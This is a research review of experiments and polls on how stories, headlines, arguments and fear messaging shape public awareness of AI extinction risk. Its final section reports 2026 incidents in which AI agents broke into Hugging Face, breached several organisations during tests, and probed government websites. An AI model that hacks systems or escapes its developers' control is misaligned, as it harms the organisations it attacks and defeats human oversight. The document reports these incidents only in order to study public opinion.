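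The table shows how much higher people scored after writing a personal story, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Subject | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the danger felt | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the danger felt | Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
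| Support for policy | Satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the first column from the second gives a rough estimate of the effect of the experts' stories. They made the dangers feel closer by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but changed support for science funding by only about −0.06 and support for satellites by about +0.13. So a conventional story can make a danger feel much closer while hardly changing what people want done about it.

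The personal stories did better, but not necessarily because they were personal. In the science funding experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, so it also had a different plot and a happier ending. The personal stories had their largest effects on people who knew little about the subject beforehand.

### Headlines and news reports

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

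One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Compared with the control group, ratings were 0.28 higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings were 0.31 higher. That difference is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and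 with that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that headlines about AI catastrophe made people take present harms less seriously. In the first, people who read about catastrophe rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest, the difference was 0.11 in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

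These ratings don't fully refute the critics. A person can rate both kinds of danger highly, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people worry much more about present risks than about possible catastrophes. In the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. The similar impact ratings are a little surprising, since the catastrophes include human extinction.

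The Existential Risk Observatory tested real news items in 2023. According to its *Paper Summary*, ten groups of 50 people from the US or the Netherlands saw an article or video, such as an explainer from Vox or a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI. Before and after, participants listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

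The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. On average, 40% of people in each group added AI to their list or moved it higher, with groups ranging from 26% to 64%. But the organisation did not count people who removed AI or moved it lower. Some people probably list events in a slightly different order each time, so part of that 40% may be chance. Every group saw a news item, so there was no comparison group to show how large that part was.

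Of these studies, only this one asked an open question about causes of extinction, so it comes closest to measuring salience. But people who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity can hardly avoid thinking of AI when they answer. The results don't show whether they would have thought of it the next day.

More recently, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied whether people's views change when articles describe AI in human terms, such as thinking or deciding. Between January and May 2026, 718 of their 815 American participants read neutral articles with or without such language. The other 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet.

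Human terms made no substantial difference to people's views of AI, just as changes in wording alone had little effect in Young and Carpenter's study. The Doomsday packet did change those views substantially. Hou and colleagues included it to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. The session required closer reading than most people give the news. Participants earned $16.50 and took 38 minutes on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

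### Arguments and counterarguments

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the chance again.

In the first of the four polls, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same, although many who lowered theirs said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts left the counterarguments out of the main poll of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

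The poll included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. So people's opinion of an argument may be a poor guide to whether it changes their mind. But only about 45 people rated each argument, so the rankings are unreliable, and AI Impacts called the exercise "small and scrappy".

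The least effective argument was that experts take the risk seriously. It included a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe, but participants' estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A commenter suggested that some people therefore lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. Campaigners who quote a number to alarm the public may reassure people who expected a higher one.

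Counterarguments may weaken a risk story less when someone answers them. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that AI may find human values easier to understand if it is trained on human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The surveys asked for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

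The median estimate rose from about 50% to 70%. That sounds like a large change, but people were choosing between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only in large steps. The mean rose by just six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more, as the table shows. (It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.)

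| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' decline came from just two people. The larger changes among newcomers are more convincing, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar pattern. But people reported their previous familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

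The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction. Their average estimate beforehand was about twice that of AI Impacts' participants, although the questions differed. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate was 22%, not 33%. Some people may also have reported a higher estimate because they had just heard Soares argue for one, even though the surveys were anonymous. Soares also co-authored the study.

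In the same survey, the share of respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Respondents could agree without ranking AI above any other problem, so this question did not measure issue priority.

### Fear, hope and dates

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation. This early test, from before 2025, had 1,200 American participants in four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lost control of it. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

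The frightening article increased risk perception most. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of its readers chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, though the three didn't differ significantly. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work, which may explain its success. This suggests that people want to hear about a workable solution as well as the danger. But feelings of hope seemed to reduce support for the pause, perhaps because hopeful people saw less need for one.

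In one study, a frightening article and a hopeful one each slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risks and discuss them. The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could have caused the increases. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

People might also ignore a danger because it seems far away. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang studied this using forecasts of job losses. In March 2024, they told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. They gave a control group no date.

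People who read that the change was close were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away, and their support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job compared with the control group. The researchers suggest that people found it more credible. But this is weak evidence that a distant date causes more worry, because one date's effect can be significant and another's not even when the two are nearly the same size.

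These results are some evidence against the idea that people give AI a low priority mainly because they expect its dangers to arrive late. However, losing a job is very different from extinction. Participants also read only one short forecast and may not have believed it. A scenario like *AI 2027* is meant to make an early date believable by explaining how events could move so quickly, and Menon and Zhang didn't test that approach.

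### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigners who want the public to demand action on AI should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician.

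Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied less from one message to another. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly, but it measures only relative preferences, so some theme has to come last. The order could be the same whether every message persuaded people to act or none did. People were also predicting their own reactions, and AI Impacts' control argument suggests they may not do this well.

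Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could change the average a lot. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Trippenbach and colleagues report a further weakness in the result for jobs. In their focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

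The paper is a collaboration between the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find that some kind of campaign works. They have no obvious reason to play down extinction, since they believe that the risk is real and hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to laws that reduce it. Other researchers in this area have commitments too. Soares has written a book about extinction, and the Existential Risk Observatory exists to raise awareness of it.

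Trippenbach and colleagues think *AI 2027* feels unrealistic and easy to dismiss partly because people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI's abilities double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, but someone who expects the first four months' increase to keep repeating would predict only sevenfold growth. Their explanation is plausible, but the scenario describes what happens at each stage, so readers don't have to work out the growth themselves. No one has tested whether that helps.

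Another argument is that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect with their own lives. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results partly support this. Personal stories made both dangers feel closer, but support for policy rose much more in one experiment than in the other.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk. But they remained far below searches for "AI suicide", which rose after news reports about people who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until another such report in August 2025. These patterns may reflect real events more than which message works best, because a death gives people a news story to look up and a warning about extinction doesn't.

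They cite *The Day After* as a film that did mobilise people, and attribute this to many viewers having lived through the Second World War. The surveys from 1983, however, show little effect on people's views on policy.

The message test is consistent with the experiments in which warnings about catastrophe increased concern. Hoes and Gilardi's study, like the one on fear and hope, compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings with one another. A message about extinction can convince a father that the danger is real, but he may still be more likely to sign a petition about his daughter's job. That would also fit The Argument's poll, in which many people thought extinction was likely but few made AI a top issue.

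There is less support for Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that extinction messages could be counterproductive because people avoid thinking about death. The frightening article made people slightly more willing to learn about AI risks and discuss them, though the study measured only their intentions. A better test would send people a real petition with a randomly chosen message about extinction or jobs and count the signatures. Hoes and Gilardi gave people a petition on responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs.

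### What no one has tested

None of these studies tested a full-length scenario such as *AI 2027*. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts. Each expert read one of four passages, including one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid scenario of the near future. With about 28 people per passage, the survey could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if it was at least about 0.75 standard deviations. That is more than twice the average effect of stories on beliefs in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues. A short passage also gives readers less chance than a full-length scenario to become absorbed in a plot.

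None of the studies followed people for weeks, either. The Existential Risk Observatory points to earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it didn't check whether the effects it found lasted. Only its study measured whether people named AI as a cause of extinction without prompting, and it did so in the same survey that showed them the news item.

One experiment could fill all three gaps. Half the participants would read *AI 2027*, the other half would read an equally long story about something else, and everyone would answer the open question about extinction four weeks later. If 10% of the comparison group named AI, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 15% among the scenario's readers. Several of the experiments described here had larger samples, but getting people to read the whole scenario and come back a month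 later would take more effort.

The table lists the existing studies in order of their fieldwork. Those from before 2025 are best read as history.

| Study | Fieldwork | People | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | By 2018 | 1,000 | With and without the "killer robots" label or a reminder of films | Opposition to autonomous weapons | No overall effect; the reminder mattered only for devoted fans |
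| Existential Risk Observatory | 2023 | 500 | Before and after a news item | Estimated chance of extinction; open question | 13.5% to 20.3%; 40% added AI or moved it up |
| Ward and colleagues | About 2023 | 1,794 | One victim or statistics | Concern about AI risks | 0.06 higher with one victim |
| Johanna | Before 2025 | 1,200 | Three articles and a control group | Risk perception; support for regulation | "Extremely high" risk: 9% after the frightening article, 2% in the control group; all articles increased support |
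| AI Impacts | By 2024 | About 570 | Before and after an argument | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up 1.3 points without counterarguments; mostly down with them |
| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | 2,440 | Three dates and a control group | Worry about jobs; support for policy | Slightly more worry; almost no change in support |
| Hoes and Gilardi | February–June 2024 | 10,800 | Headlines or none | AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
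| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,063 | 18 messages against one another | Which messages people found most compelling | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Hou and colleagues | January–May 2026 | 815, of whom 97 read warnings | Before and after reading | Views of AI | Substantial change after the warnings |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 | Before and after an event | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | Mean up six points |
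| Ashkinaze and colleagues (not about AI risk) | Published 2026 | 1,901 | Personal story, expert's story or unrelated writing | Closeness; support for policy | Closeness up in both experiments; support clearly up in one |

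## What did the AI incidents of 2026 do to public awareness?

No experiment had tested how people react when AI systems actually do something alarming. Events in the summer of 2026 provided a rough test, though without a control group.

Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its systems had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters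 reported a fourth incident in early September.

People inside the industry then began issuing their own warnings. In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should pace their AI development, and The Blaze reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

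These incidents had what Slovic called signal value. A break-in by a company's own software suggests that the company may not have the software under control, even if the break-in does little damage. Few people conclude much from break-ins by human hackers, which are common.

### How many people name AI

The best evidence on salience is in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). Since 2022 the organisation has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question doesn't mention AI. The table shows the share who named AI, with a margin of error calculated for a random sample of 300.

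| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error, in points | Average monthly change since the last survey, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 | +1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 | +0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 | +0.45 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5 | about +1.25 |

Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and OpenAI's pause in training can't explain the 34%, because all three happened after people answered the latest survey. The Observatory gives no exact date for the survey, but its post refers to a "rogue AI summer" and was online by late August, before any of those events.

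The Observatory counts someone as aware if AI or something similar is among their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. The rule is simple enough to apply consistently, which matters most for measuring a trend. It probably includes a few people who were thinking of a computer failure, and it misses anyone who wrote "technology" and meant AI.

It also misses people who know about the risk but can think of three likelier ones. One reader made this objection when the Existential Risk Observatory published the December 2025 result. The reader added that a place in the top three reveals little about how probable someone thinks an event is, since even a person who considers extinction almost impossible has to list three causes. The Observatory's author accepted both points but doubted they mattered much, because few people have three other extinction risks in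 mind. The surveys also asked for a probability of extinction, but many people who saw no risk from AI still gave one, sometimes a high one. The two measures usually showed similar trends.

Because the question mentions extinction, it measures whether people think of AI when prompted to think about the end of humanity. They may not think of AI at any other time. Another reader concluded from a quarter of the public naming AI that campaigners had nearly succeeded in raising awareness, but that is true only if awareness means connecting AI with extinction when asked.

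If the samples are comparable, the latest rise is probably real. The standard error of the difference between 24% and 34% is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037

so the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys.

The Observatory also says awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this more speculative. Between April 2024 and December 2025 the share grew by 0.45 points a month, and at that rate it would have grown by another 3.6 points by August 2026. That is within the confidence interval, so awareness may have kept rising at the same rate.

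The sample is a larger problem than the arithmetic, because the Observatory recruits people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they are not a random sample of Americans. If Prolific's users have become more familiar with AI than other people, the share naming AI could rise faster among them than in the country as a whole. People who know more about AI do seem to be more concerned about it. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, from MarketingProfs, reports a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The Observatory also warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself.

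### Questions asked more than once

Pollsters word their questions so differently that only repeated questions can reliably show a change over the summer. YouGov has the longest series on prompted concern about extinction. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and that November 43% were (YouGov, 2023). If the 36% from late 2024 is comparable, concern fell over those 20 months. The share naming AI in the Observatory's surveys rose slightly over the same period, so people may have thought of AI a little more often but worried about it less.

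Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Chance can't plausibly explain the liberals' 19-point rise, because it would rarely produce a change of more than about nine points even if each poll had included only 250 liberals.

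But those polls were three years apart, so we can't tell from them whether liberals changed their minds in August 2026 or long before. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. That includes AI, so people worried about AI should have been concerned about this too. If they said they were, much of the liberals' rise to 61% came later in the year. This is weak evidence, because liberals and Democrats are not the same people, and YouGov's respondents in 2023 worried more about specific causes of extinction than about extinction in general.

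Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives a better baseline, because the survey ended less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Between 22 and 28 June, 52% of 3,488 adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase had happened by 2023. Concern kept rising among younger adults, 55% of whom were now more concerned than excited. If Pew's next survey shows a sudden rise among the older group, whose views had barely moved for three years, something probably changed after June. However, the question is about daily life, and someone could fear rogue agents and still enjoy using a chatbot.

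### How worried people were by autumn

A single poll can show how high concern was, but not whether the incidents raised it. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. In it, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Fewer saw a high risk of job losses (65%) or of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%). The summer's break-ins may explain why hacking ranked above these other risks, but without an earlier poll we can't tell whether it would have done so in June too.

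In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. An even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others, although the summer's news had been about AI acting on its own. Most also thought the country needed AI to stay competitive and had to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down.

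Support for regulation was already so high that the incidents could hardly have raised it much. In a poll that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. Support for a pause was lower in Politico's September poll (48%) than in YouGov's 2023 poll (57%). This doesn't show that the incidents made a pause less popular, because YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI, while Politico offered continued development as the alternative, and 22% of its respondents didn't know.

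### What else could have caused the change?

The Observatory suggests that the rise to 34% may have come from faster progress in AI, the incidents and the media attention they got. Nobody interviewed its participants in June, so the whole ten-point rise could have happened before anyone had heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

Opinion of AI was already getting worse by then. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults from mid-March. 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 percentage points more than in April 2025, and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) describes Chapman University's spring survey of American fears. Fears about AI were among the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political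 process third and harm to the economy seventh. Both surveys show that AI was on people's minds before it attacked anyone, but these are ordinary political and economic worries, so they don't explain why more people would name AI as a cause of extinction.

More capable products could explain this gradual rise. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured, and that a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. If the products were frightening people, those who used them most should be the most worried, because they see the improvement first. The evidence on this conflicts. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never did. But the Chapman survey found in 2026 that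 people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The results may differ because the surveys asked about different fears, or because frequent users in 2023 were more often enthusiasts who had read about AI's dangers, while those in 2026 were more often office workers who use it for email.

The effect of news volume is harder to separate from the effect of the incidents, because most people learn of an incident only through the news. In the Observatory's series, the share naming AI rose at about the same monthly rate between December 2022 and April 2023 as it did in 2026. There was no attack by AI agents in those earlier months, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released, became a success, and an open letter called for a pause. Heavy coverage of AI may therefore be enough to produce a rise like the latest one. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need to compare weeks with equal amounts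 of AI coverage, some about break-ins and some about new products or company profits. No one seems to have done this for 2026.

Warnings by insiders are a plausible cause of the fear that pollsters found in mid-September. Politico's interviews began on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says the results followed warnings from industry figures. But the poll had no earlier result for the same question, so it can't show that the warnings changed public opinion. Some of the warnings were better evidence than others. Coxon gave up a job to make his, and according to NDTV he left before his equity had vested. A chief executive who calls his industry's products dangerously powerful may be sincere, but he is also telling investors that the products are powerful. Marcus made the same complaint about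 *AI 2027*.

Party politics best explains YouGov's figures. Concern rose only among liberals, although conservatives also had the chance to hear about the incidents. If the incidents alone had changed opinion, concern should have risen in both groups. President Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, and many conservatives may have followed his lead. Alternatively, the incidents may have worried conservatives and the president reassured them, leaving their overall level of concern unchanged.

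Democrats have also turned against AI for reasons unrelated to rogue agents. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Some of their fear of extinction may come from a general dislike of AI and the companies that make it.

The size of the political gap depends on the question. In the table, YouGov's first and third rows compare liberals with conservatives, Politico's row compares people by their 2024 vote, and the other rows compare them by party.

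| Poll | Date | Answer | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov | Early 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
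| ABC and others, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

In Politico's poll, 17% of people on the left and the same share on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News found in the same week that views of AI didn't closely follow party. Politics probably explains some of the change since 2023, but even on the right a large minority was worried.

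### Has it lasted?

Polls from October and November 2026 show that concern was still high. Besides the ABC poll, an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Neither poll repeated a question about extinction from August or September, so they can't show whether concern had started to fall.

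It was also too early to tell whether public concern would fade as it does after other disasters. After a flood, researchers can track concern over years without another flood, but in this case the longest gap between alarming news stories was a few weeks. OpenAI's pause came only about five weeks before the midterm elections on 3 November. YouGov's earlier figures suggest that concern might fall in a quieter period, since it may have dropped by ten points in the 20 months after April 2023.

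The priority the public gave AI hardly changed. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, the share whose answers fell in the category that includes AI rose to only 1% in August and September. It had also been 1% in April, before any of these incidents were public, and then fallen, so even this small rise may not reflect a real change in opinion.

The election polls are consistent with this. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The same two issues came first when CBS News (2026) asked voters to choose from a list. In a survey before the election, the economy and living costs also came well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

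AI affected the election through data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In the CBS News exit poll, over half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas still made data centres central to their campaigns, and both won.

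Opposition to data centres had little to do with rogue agents. In the Quinnipiac poll in March, 65% of Americans already opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose a local data centre, but CBS News didn't report whether the harms they expected included extinction. Data centres became an election issue and the attack on Hugging Face didn't, perhaps because voters can see the buildings and their effect on electricity bills.

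The incidents therefore don't seem to have closed the gap in The Argument's poll from just before the summer, when many voters expected extinction but few made AI a priority. AI may still have risen in people's priorities, for example from twentieth place to tenth, but a question about the single most important problem would miss that. A pollster could check by repeating a poll from before July that had people rank a full list of issues, using the same list.

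### Did earlier stories shape how people understood the incidents?

People who had read *AI 2027* or seen a film about machines turning on people already had a story to fit the news into. In the model by Bordalo and colleagues, the news should remind them of the story because the two are similar, and the story should then help them imagine where the incident might lead. An attack on a company that hosts software is dull to picture, and it is not obvious how it could end in human extinction, but a remembered story can supply the missing steps.

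The evidence that this happened is anecdotal. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, about its October poll, he brought up *The Terminator*. "People relate to that," he said. But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He used the film to describe the danger, and nothing he said suggests that it made him more afraid or affected what he wanted the government to do. The AP's article also described the loss of control over AI as "once the stuff of science fiction", so some readers got the comparison from a journalist.

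Pollsters don't seem to have asked people whether a film, book or scenario affected how they understood the incidents. Comparing readers of *AI 2027* with everyone else after the summer wouldn't show whether the scenario had an effect, because its readers, like disaster film audiences, are self-selected, and some probably looked it up because of the news.

The Observatory may already have relevant data, because its participants answer in their own words and it counts "robots" as well as "AI". If films were shaping people's answers, we might expect the share saying "robots" to have risen after the incidents, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were software without bodies. If only mentions of "AI" rose, people were more likely using the language of the news. The Observatory invites anyone interested in the data to get in touch, but about 100 people named AI in the latest survey,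 so only a large shift would show.

A better test would use the next incident. Researchers could ask a few thousand people now which AI stories they know and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then question the same people again after the incident is reported. If the stories matter, concern should rise more among people who knew one than among people who didn't but were equally worried beforehand. Researchers could also remind a random half of the sample of a story before asking about the incident, as Young and Carpenter did with robot films. Their reminder affected only devoted fans, but in 2018 there was no recent attack by AI agents that it could have led people to see differently.
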